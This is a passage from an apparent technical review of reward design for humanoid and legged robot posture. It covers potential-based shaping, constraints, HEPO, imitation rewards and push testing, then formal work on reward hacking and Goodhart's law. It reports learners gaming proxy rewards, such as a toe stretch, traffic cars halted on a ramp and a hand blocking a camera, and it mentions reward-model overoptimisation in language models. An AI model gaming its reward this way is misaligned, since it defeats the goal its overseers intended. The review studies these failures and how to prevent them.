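When an episode ends after T steps, the cancellation leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T). If a fall ends the episode, T depends on the policy, and the height term, meant only as a hint, can reward the robot for falling early. Suppose the potential is 10 times the torso height in meters, the discount factor is 0.99, and a walking robot's episode ends when its torso sinks to 1.0 m. A robot that falls at step 20 keeps 0.99²⁰ × 10 = 8.2 points, while one still upright after 1,000 steps keeps less than a thousandth of a point.

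In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grzes (2017) fixes this by setting the potential of every final state to zero. The robot then loses all its potential when it falls, so the total is −Φ(s₀) again. Running out of time is different, because the robot could have carried on. If the learner adds an estimate of future reward at that point, as Reda and colleagues recommended, the potential should keep its ordinary value.

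This method does not fix the basic reward. If that reward depends on forward speed and ignores how the robot moves, and a humanoid scores highest by sliding on its hips, sliding will still score highest after the designer adds torso height as a potential. The same applies to the twisted waist in Bora's experiments. A potential that falls as the waist turns would penalize the robot for turning it, but not for keeping it turned. The designer has to decide which terms are hints and which are part of the goal, and put only the hints in a potential.

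### A running humanoid with both kinds of reward

In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues at MIT tested both kinds of reward in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run and turn on command, with its arms fixed and the policy controlling ten leg joints. A basic reward covered speed, turning, effort and falls. Three further terms rewarded an upright torso, a body height near 0.6 m, and legs that point forwards and match each other. One version included these terms directly in the reward at every step, another used each as a potential, and a third left them out.

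Over ten training runs each, the three versions ended with similar scores on the basic reward. The version with potentials reached a slightly higher score slightly sooner. Its runs also differed less, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the basic reward alone. With only ten runs per version, a twofold difference in variance could easily be chance.

Jeon and colleagues got clearer evidence by varying the weight of one term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. With potentials, performance changed little over most of this range, but with direct rewards, a large weight made the policy run worse in order to satisfy the extra term. The upright term did the most damage, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. Designers spend much of their time tuning such weights, so it helps that potentials still work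 when a weight is off by a factor of several.

The designers gave up some control over body height by using the height term as a potential instead of a direct reward. The robot ran at an average height of 0.639 m with the potential and 0.596 m with the direct reward, against a target of 0.6 m. The potential led to a better running height if the target was only a rough guess, but it would have been the wrong choice if the robot had to fit under something.

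The effect on leg posture is harder to interpret. With the basic reward alone, robots tended to run with their legs turned inward, which probably helped them avoid falling early in training but made fast turns worse. Adding either version of the extra reward corrected this. A potential-based reward cannot change which gait is best, so the correction suggests that the legs stayed turned inward because learning had stalled.

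However, the MIT version was not quite a true potential. Discounting inside the extra term made training unstable, so the team used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the learner went on discounting its returns at 0.99. The sum then no longer cancels completely. It comes to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …],

which is a constant plus the direct reward at 1% of its weight. Since the potential for height had half the weight of the direct version, the remaining pull towards 0.6 m was a two-hundredth as strong. That is evidently too weak to hold the robot there, but the guarantee is no longer exact. The kneeling example suggests why the proper form can cause trouble. It charges a robot 0.014 per step for standing with its head at 1.4 m and only 0.008 for kneeling, and a learner that judges from short stretches of experience may take that as a reason to stay low.

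### Height and tilt as limits

Sometimes posture is part of the goal, but the designer needs it to be good enough and has no use for more. A *constraint* expresses this directly. Let g be the allowed tilt minus the actual tilt. The learner then maximises the reward subject to the condition that the discounted sum of g over an episode is on average at least zero. The usual way to solve such a problem is to maximise

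reward + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …,

where each λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that the algorithm sets during training. While the robot breaks a limit, that limit's weight grows. Once the robot keeps within it, the weight shrinks, but never below zero. The designer chooses limits in degrees or metres, which are easier to judge than the value of a degree of tilt in points.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, left out the reward altogether. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six legs that lengthen like telescopes, with wheels at the ends, and it had to stand up from a random starting pose. They used five kinds of constraint:

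- At the last step, each hip angle must be within 0.001 radians of its target and each leg extension within 1 mm.
- The robot must not end in a fallen state, which means more than five wheel joints higher than the hips.
- The body must not touch the floor.
- No hip may turn faster than 2 radians per second.
- At the last step, the body must be level to within about 0.6°.

The pose and level constraints apply only at the end, so the robot gets no reward for settling for a half-way posture. This also removes most of the guidance a height term gives. To compensate, the team started training near the upright pose and gradually moved the starting position further away.

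For comparison, Ishihara and colleagues trained policies on five hand-made rewards. They scored the final pose from 0 to 1, with 1 being a perfect match. From the two starting poses they show, the policy trained with constraints scored 0.930 both times, and the best hand-made reward scored 0.750 and 0.751. That reward was based on the change in the pose score from one step to the next, much like a potential, plus the full score at the end. They don't claim that no reward could work, and they tried only five. Their learning algorithm also mattered, since two of the three existing constraint methods they tried failed on the same task.

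Without further training, the real robot then stood up from all 19 starting poses in the test, nine of which were harder than those in simulation.

### Leaning right up to the limit

A constraint can have the same weakness as a fall limit. Suppose leaning forward lets a robot walk faster, and each extra degree of lean adds b to the reward. With a squared penalty, the best lean depends on the size of b, but with a 10° limit it is 10° however small b is, because leaning isn't penalized below the limit. The designer should therefore set the limit at a posture that would be acceptable all the time.

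If the learned posture weight stays well above zero at the end of training, the rest of the training signal is still pushing against the limit. At 10° the weight settles at b, because the robot would gain reward by leaning further if the weight were smaller and would straighten up if it were larger.

Dropping the reward, as the Tachyon team did, removes one source of pressure, but constraints can push against each other. They tested the effect of adding them one at a time, averaging ten runs of each trained policy:

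| Constraints | Pose score | Body contact | Fastest leg-joint speed | Final roll / pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falls | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 rad/s | 3.9° / 5.7° |
| + body contact | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 rad/s | 6.9° / 3.8° |
| + leg speed | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 rad/s | 3.8° / 4.7° |
| + level body | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 rad/s | 0.06° / 0.06° |

Forbidding body contact made the legs swing three times as fast, because no constraint yet covered speed. The next constraint corrected the speed but left the body tilted by about 4°, and the last one levelled it. At each stage, the problem appeared in a quantity that nobody had limited, as with Bora's waist joint. Some body contact remained even with the full set of constraints, although its limit was zero.

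A robot can also satisfy a limit on an average while behaving in ways the limit was meant to prevent. If average tilt is limited to 10°, the robot can stand perfectly straight for eight-ninths of the time and lie flat for the rest. With discounting, touching the floor near the end of an episode also counts for less than touching it at the start. Limiting how often the tilt may exceed 10° fixes the first problem but not the second.

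Ishihara and colleagues point out that constraints alone don't suit tasks such as walking as fast as possible, where the robot should keep improving without a set limit. For such tasks, they suggest combining constraints with a reward.

### Keeping posture terms only while they help

An upright posture may help a fast-walking robot early in training but hinder it later. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) addresses this by constraining task performance. It separates the *task reward*, such as distance covered, from the *heuristic reward*, which contains the designer's hints. Its method, HEPO, trains two policies together. One maximises only the heuristic reward. The other maximises both rewards but must do at least as well on the task as the first.

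A Lagrange multiplier α enforces the condition, so the second policy's reward at each step is

(1 + α) × task reward + heuristic reward.

If the second policy falls behind on the task, α rises and the hints count for relatively less. If it moves ahead, α falls back towards zero. Each policy gathers half of the experience and both learn from all of it, so the method needs no more simulation than ordinary training.

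In the humanoid task, the heuristic reward gives 2 points for every step the robot survives, a bonus when its torso leans less than about 22°, and a fixed penalty for a fall. It also includes the task reward, which is progress towards a target. Lee and colleagues report the humanoid's result only as a training curve, but they give overall figures for 29 tasks, 20 of which involve pairs of robot hands. On average, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. This advantage is modest, but experts had already tuned the heuristic rewards heavily.

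HEPO helped more when the hints were poor. Twelve graduate students each wrote a reward for a robot arm that had to open a drawer, and two of them made a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where 1 is the result with the experts' reward, ordinary training on the students' rewards scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94. Both scores leave out the best and worst quarter of runs.

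Potential-based shaping did badly in both experiments. Over the 29 tasks it was no better than the task reward alone, and with the students' rewards it scored 0.00. This is consistent with the MIT results, because the MIT humanoid's basic reward already rewarded speed at every step, so it could learn to run without shaping. The drawer task gives a reward only once the drawer is open, so the arm may never learn to open it, even though that is still the best policy.

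HEPO has a similar weakness when neither policy ever succeeds. Both policies then score zero on the task, so the condition holds and α doesn't change. The quality of the hints still matters, since the students' better rewards also produced better results with HEPO. HEPO also uses posture only as a means of improving the task score. If the task reward measures only progress, HEPO doesn't favor a good walk over an ugly shuffle that gets further, so a designer who cares about posture has to include it in the task reward.

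### Posture by example

Designers who can't describe a good posture may still be able to show one. In imitation training, the reward measures how closely the robot matches the joint angles of a reference motion. A common form is

reward = exp(−k × squared errors),

where k sets how quickly the reward falls. A robot that stays on its knees matches a getting-up motion only while the reference is kneeling too. When the reference leans forward, lowering the head earns reward straight away, which a height term can't offer. The second stage of HumanUP relied on this.

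Adding the squared errors is safer than averaging them. Suppose one of 20 joints misses its target by 60° and the rest are perfect. With k = 2 and angles in radians, the robot still gets 90% of the full reward if the formula averages the squared errors, but only 11% if it adds them.

The reference motion usually comes from recordings of people or a separate optimisation program. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) say that rewards based on a reference are brittle and take a lot of work to design, because designers must adapt the motion to each robot and each variation in behaviour, such as a new speed. References also work badly when a robot changes from one gait to another. After a push, a robot may need to step somewhere that the reference doesn't, and it loses reward for doing so. Jeon and colleagues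 warn that a policy can fit the reference instead of the task.

*HuB* (2025) taught a real robot to stand on one leg by imitating recorded motions, after discarding recordings with poor balance. Bora had to correct a leg lift because his humanoid couldn't balance while performing it. Imitation therefore shifts much of the designer's work from designing the reward to preparing the reference motions.

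### Pushing the finished robot

These methods all change training, but none of them shows whether the resulting robot works well. To test that, van Marum and colleagues built a set of physical tests for Digit, a humanoid made by Agility. The tests measure whether the robot falls when pushed, how far it drifts while turning on the spot, how far it walks on a timed command, and how much energy it uses.

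They needed the tests partly because they wanted a reward that specified as little as possible. Their first version rewarded only the commanded speed and direction and an upright body, and the robot learned to hop on both feet. Several changes, including adding a height term, could each turn the hop into a walk. The most reliable was a reward for having only one foot on the ground, which the robot earned if this had happened within the last 0.2 seconds. When told to stand, the robot received the same reward whatever its feet did. A reward for keeping both feet down would have penalised the steps that a robot takes to save itself from falling. The final reward still contains a height term, weighted a quarter as heavily as the tilt term.

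The pushing device is a weight on a rope tied to the robot at a height of 1.22 m. Magnets release the weight, and a timer disconnects the rope. The team applied forces of 79 to 214 newtons, up to about half the robot's weight, for 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. They made up to five attempts at each setting and stopped at the first fall to protect the robot.

Their policy handled pushes from the front and back better than a policy whose reward used a clock to time each step. But it failed completely against the strongest backward push, and it sometimes survived a strong push from the side but fell after a weaker one. Informal testing had not revealed this.

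The training conditions caused the failure. The simulated pushes reached 800 newtons but lasted only 0.02 seconds. Force times duration gives the impulse, which determines how much speed a push adds. The strongest training push had an impulse of 16 newton-seconds, about the same as the weakest test push (79 × 0.2 = 15.8). The strongest test push, at 107, was nearly seven times larger. The team retrained the policy with longer pushes, of up to 200 newtons for 0.5 seconds, and kept the same reward, including its height and posture terms. The new policy survived every push in the test.

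Five successes at one setting are weak evidence, but the clean result across many settings is much more convincing. The team chose the new training pushes to resemble the test, though, so the test no longer shows how the robot would handle other kinds of push, such as a blow to the shoulder.

No single design did best on all the other measurements. When commanded to walk at 1 m/s for ten seconds, Agility's own controller averaged 0.74 m/s, the clock-based policy 1.04 and the one-foot policy 1.13, although the one-foot policy had been slightly too slow in simulation. Agility's controller drifted by up to two metres during a 30-second turn, far more than the learned policies, but it used the least energy per metre. The team estimated that the learned policies wasted at least 33 joules per metre by stamping their feet. The team couldn't measure the retrained policy's walking speed and energy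 use because the robot was damaged, so the policy's better balance may have come with less accurate speed or higher energy use.

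## Formal results on when a proxy stops tracking the goal

Van Marum and colleagues pushed their robot to test how well it kept its balance. Other researchers have tried to predict mathematically when a higher reward will mean a worse result. They write both the proxy and the goal as formulas, then ask how far a learner can raise the proxy's value before the goal's value falls.

An invented example makes their answers easier to compare. A robot can spend an episode in one of four ways, and each has a height score and a value for the goal of standing securely:

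| Policy | Height score | Goal value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 0.1 | 0 |
| Kneeling | 0.6 | 0 |
| Standing | 1.0 | 1 |
| Unstable stretch on the toes | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Correlation alone is little help in predicting which policy scores highest. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.65, high enough to make height look like a reasonable proxy, yet the toe stretch has the highest score even though standing is the best policy. If the stretch scored 0.95 instead of 1.1, standing would come first, but the correlation would rise only to 0.72.

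### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and J₂ its expected return under the goal. The rewards are hackable if there are policies a and b for which

J₁(a) < J₁(b) and J₂(a) > J₂(b).

Standing and the toe stretch are such a pair, so the height score is hackable. Lying and kneeling don't make it hackable, because they are equally good under the goal and the definition allows ties.

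Counting height only up to 1.0 fixes this for the four policies, because standing and the stretch then tie, and the proxy and the goal no longer rank any pair in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any goal and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the goal's ranking. However, with a tie, the reward doesn't favor standing over the stretch, so the robot may still end up on its toes.

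The capped score also stops being safe once the robot can choose at random. Suppose it tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to stand or lie down. It matches kneeling's height score of 0.6 if it stands in 56% of episodes, and kneeling's goal value of 0 if it never stands. At any percentage between these, its average height score is lower than kneeling's but its goal value is higher. If it stands in 28% of episodes, for example, its average height score is 0.35 and its goal value is 0.28.

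The same argument works for every policy whose two matching percentages differ. To avoid a misranked pair, the percentages must agree for all policies, which means that the proxy and the goal rank all policies identically. A reward that merely resembles the goal doesn't meet this condition, but potential-based shaping does, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that can't store the outcome of a coin toss and instead choose their actions at random at every step. The result holds for any set that contains a policy along with all small variations on it. The policies that score well on the proxy and the nearly deterministic policies both form such sets, so looking only at either group doesn't help. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A robot's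 joint angles vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't directly cover robots.

The definition is also very strict, so it counts even harmless misrankings. The capped score ranks a policy that kneels above one that stands 28% of the time, but a learner that can stand more often will soon abandon both. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this strictness and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking.

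"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses a cleaning robot to illustrate what a reward can safely leave out. Suppose an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen matter equally, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is unhackable, because a higher reward never comes with a worse overall result. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because a clean attic then ranks above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, the things a reward omits must matter no more in total than any one thing it includes. A reward for height and tilt omits the waist, the feet and the force of the movement, so it would be hard to defend by that standard.

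### Why the goal can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues describe geometrically which policies a learner will visit and in what order, which the concept of hackability doesn't cover. They represent each policy as a point, with one coordinate for every combination of state and action. Each coordinate is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return is a weighted sum of its coordinates, with weights given by the reward function.

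All possible policies fill a *polytope*, a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions, whose corners are policies without randomness. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and maximising the reward means going as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

If the robot in the example chooses one behaviour per episode, its policy is four probabilities that add up to 1, and the polytope is a tetrahedron with one behaviour at each corner. In this simple case, once we subtract the average from both the height score and the goal, the cosine of the angle between them equals their correlation, 0.65, so the angle is 49°. If the angle were zero, the two would rank all policies identically.

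Now let the learner start with equal probabilities and always move in the direction that raises height fastest:

| Point on the path | Lying | Kneeling | Standing | Toe stretch | Height score | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Lying reaches zero | 0 | 20.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Kneeling reaches zero | 0 | 0 | 44.4% | 55.6% | 1.06 | 0.61 |
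| End | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.30 |

The learner first gives up lying and kneeling, which have no goal value, so the goal value rises with the height score. After that, it can gain height only by replacing standing with the toe stretch. This last stage adds 0.04 to the height score and halves the goal value.

In general, if the learner starts inside the solid and the angle between the proxy and the goal is below 90°, the goal must rise at first. When the path hits a wall, it turns and follows the wall in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest, which may lead away from the goal. Each further wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the late gains in proxy reward are the smallest and carry the most risk of moving away from the goal.

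### When to stop

The same picture gives a stopping rule. Suppose the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most θ, and let φ be the angle between the proxy and the learner's current direction. If φ + θ is more than 90°, performance on some goal that fits this belief is already falling, so training should stop. Karwowski and colleagues express this rule as stopping when the proxy's rate of increase per unit of distance through the polytope drops below sin θ times the steepest possible rate.

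In the example, φ is 0° on the first stretch of the path, 62° on the second and 85° on the third. With θ at its true value of 49°, the rule stops at the first wall, where the goal value is 0.50, higher than the final 0.30 but lower than the 0.61 at the next wall. A designer who believed that θ was at most 28° would have stopped at the best point by luck, and one who believed it was 5° would have continued to the toe stretch.

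Karwowski and colleagues tested their account on small artificial problems, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They created a true reward and a series of proxies increasingly distant from it, then trained on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. The experiments produced 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their stopping rule, which used the actual angle, prevented every fall but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem.

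The 19.3% comes from rewards that were random numbers, so it doesn't estimate how often height rewards fail. A designer chooses height because it usually accompanies standing. A humanoid also has far more ways to move than any of these problems allowed. To use the rule on a humanoid, a designer would have to estimate from sample runs how often the robot visits each situation, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of resources and give noisy results.

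### More capable learners

Suppose a small neural network can't balance the robot on its toes. Standing then earns the highest height score the network can reach, so the proxy works perfectly. A larger network learns to stretch the robot up onto its toes, which raises the height score by a tenth but lowers the goal value from 1 to 0.3.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this effect in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies and trained networks whose sizes differed by factors of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the task. The true reward fell with five of the proxies, and with four of those it fell suddenly at some network size as the behaviour changed.

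In one traffic task, a learned policy controlled cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. The goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. With smaller networks, the controlled cars merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the controlled cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed high because most cars were already on the highway, but the few on the ramp never arrived.

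Training time, precision of control and quality of information mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, training longer on a proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More infection testing in the COVID task, which gave the policy better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

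A high correlation between proxy and true reward did little to keep the true reward from falling. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy, both early in training and when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually lower for the trained policy but still clearly positive, even though the true reward had fallen. Only one traffic task had a negative correlation.

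They also tested detectors meant to catch bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Random guessing would score 50%. The best score on any task was 88.9%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so a designer couldn't have known beforehand which one to trust.

More capability can also help, so these experiments don't show that weaker learners are safer in general. With another Riverraid proxy, larger networks flew better and earned more true reward. Tao and colleagues' character learned to stand more easily when it was stronger. More capability helps when learning has stalled short of the goal, but does harm when the behaviour that scores highest on the proxy isn't the intended one.

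### Staying close to a known policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan compare the learner with a *base policy*, an existing way of doing the task. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates positively with the goal over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

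Whether a policy counts as hacking depends on the base policy it is compared with. If the base policy chooses among the example robot's four behaviours with equal probability, its goal value is 0.325. Always stretching gives 0.3, which is slightly lower, so it counts as hacking. If the base policy instead lies down in 70% of episodes and does each of the other three behaviours in 10%, its goal value is 0.13. Always stretching is then an improvement and does not count as hacking, although the stretch is just as unstable.

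The advantage of the definition is that it leads to a guarantee. With r for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, *Correlated Proxies* proves that

goal gain / σ(goal) ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from it. It is the average of (new frequency / old frequency) − 1 over everything the new policy does. A behaviour that becomes four times as common enters the average as 3, and one that becomes a hundred times as common enters as 99.

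The remedy is to maximise the proxy minus λ√χ². The theory gives the weight λ as σ(proxy) × √(1 − r²), which is about 0.30 for the robot that chose at random. The best policy under this objective kneels in 15% of episodes, stands in 40% and stretches in about 46%. The inequality guarantees that its goal value is at least 0.43, and the actual value is 0.53. This is higher than the value of either the base policy or the pure stretch, but well below that of always standing.

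In this case, no penalty weight makes always standing score higher than always stretching, because both behaviours were equally common under the base policy and so receive the same penalty for departing from it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for this problem in small grid tasks. In many cases, no weight made a truly better policy score higher than both the safe starting policy and the policy that exploited the proxy.

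The penalty works much better if the base policy rarely does the wrong thing. Suppose the base policy stands in 35% of episodes, lies in 30%, kneels in 30% and stretches in only 5%. Any penalty weight from 0.04 to 0.28 then ranks a policy that always stands above both the base policy and a policy that always stretches. People rarely finish on their toes when they get up, so recordings of them getting up might make a good base.

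But the guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that does anything the base policy never does. If the base policy never stands, the theorem doesn't cover a policy that learns to stand. The theorem is therefore more useful for improving a robot that already gets up than for teaching one from scratch.

*Correlated Proxies* tested the penalty on five tasks, four of which appear in the table. The numbers are true rewards, so higher is better:

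| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, adding the penalty changed the policy from worse than the base policy to better. The policy trained with it gained 84% of the available improvement in traffic and 86% in insulin treatment, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These results use the best of several penalty weights, and finding it required measuring the true reward, which a designer usually can't do.

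A more common method penalises changes in the actions the policy takes in each situation, but it didn't improve on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Giving slightly too little insulin is a small change in action, but over many hours it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Likewise, a slightly stronger push at the ankle on every step could raise a robot onto its toes. Penalising the policy for reaching unusual situations accounts for this drift, but the algorithm must train an additional network to estimate how unusual each situation is.

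### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

A penalty for departing from old behaviour works better against some failures than others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which the paper expands, illustrates all four with people's height and their skill at basketball.

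*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the highest score is probably partly due to luck. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in a group probably isn't the best player. Likewise, the highest-scoring of many saved policies probably isn't the best one. If true quality and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's lead is luck. This is why Zhou and colleagues tested their choice on a second set of motions. The toe stretch is different because its extra height is real, so repeating the measurement wouldn't change the ranking.

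The stretch is a better example of *extremal* failure, in which very high scores occur in unusual cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, the tallest person on record was 2.72 m tall and needed leg braces to walk. Krčah's motionless towers are another example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change is sharp, which agrees with what Pan and colleagues saw. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends settling for a high but not extreme score. Similarly, the Control Suite's standing reward stops increasing once the head is above 1.4 m.

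El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how likely very large gaps between measure and goal are. A simulator fault that throws a creature into the air produces a rare but enormous gap. With enough attempts, the top score will come from the fault, however well height tracks jumping the rest of the time.

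The flipped Lego brick fits *causal* failure, in which someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. The case isn't extreme, since the brick's bottom face was only about as high as a properly stacked brick's. Garrabrant wrote that he couldn't think of a good example of causal failure from AI, and the brick may be one. His remedy is to check that the measure causes the goal before acting on the measure. For the brick, this means asking what else could raise the measured point.

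*Adversarial* failure requires somebody with a different goal, like the banks in Goodhart's original example. Manheim and Garrabrant count the "cobra effect" as adversarial. It is named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In their model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the measure. A robot's learning algorithm has no old goal, so the measure is its only goal. Even the robot hand that blocked the camera's view of an object needed no intent to deceive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, left adversarial failure out of its results because its models were too weak for adversarial strategies. The usual defence is to keep the measure secret, which can work for a final test but not for a reward, because the learner has to receive it.

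Two cases from earlier sections fit the scheme badly. Bora's reward was faulty because it left out the waist. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss measures that capture only some of the things a goal depends on, but treat them as a source of regressional or extremal failure rather than as a separate kind of failure. The characters that stopped at kneeling don't fit at all, because their learning had stalled even though standing would still have earned the highest score.

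### When the goal has no formula

All of these results require the goal as an input. Skalse and colleagues compare how the proxy and the goal rank policies, Karwowski and colleagues use the angle between the two rewards, and the penalty in *Correlated Proxies* depends on their correlation. A designer who could calculate any of these exactly would have a formula for the goal and could train on it directly.

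The researchers chose the goals in their experiments themselves. For the insulin task, Pan and colleagues took the patient's total cost as the goal and health risk as the flawed proxy. *Correlated Proxies* used the same task with health as the goal and a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin. Neither choice is a mistake, but the mathematics doesn't determine which formula is the real goal. In its fifth task, on chatbot answers, *Correlated Proxies* used a larger reward model in place of the true reward and didn't train on it directly, because enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

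A designer can still estimate the correlation by rating a sample of episodes by eye. With 100 independent episodes and a true correlation of 0.65, the estimate would usually be within about 0.11 of the true value. But the sample can miss rare behaviours. If the robot stretches on its toes once in a thousand episodes, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 will include it. If the other three behaviours are equally common, the correlation across them is 0.83, so the designer would be more confident in the height score because the sample left out the one behaviour that makes it unreliable.

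None of the experiments in these papers used a legged robot or a robot arm. Luo and colleagues' test for robot arms comes closer because it uses human labels instead of a formula for the goal, but it assumes weak optimisation.

A planner that compares many sequences of actions at every step, as POLO's did, can optimise a reward hard without any training. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that sampling-based planners like this exploit rewards learned from human preferences. Stopping training early is not enough for such a planner, because it searches for a higher score every time the robot moves.
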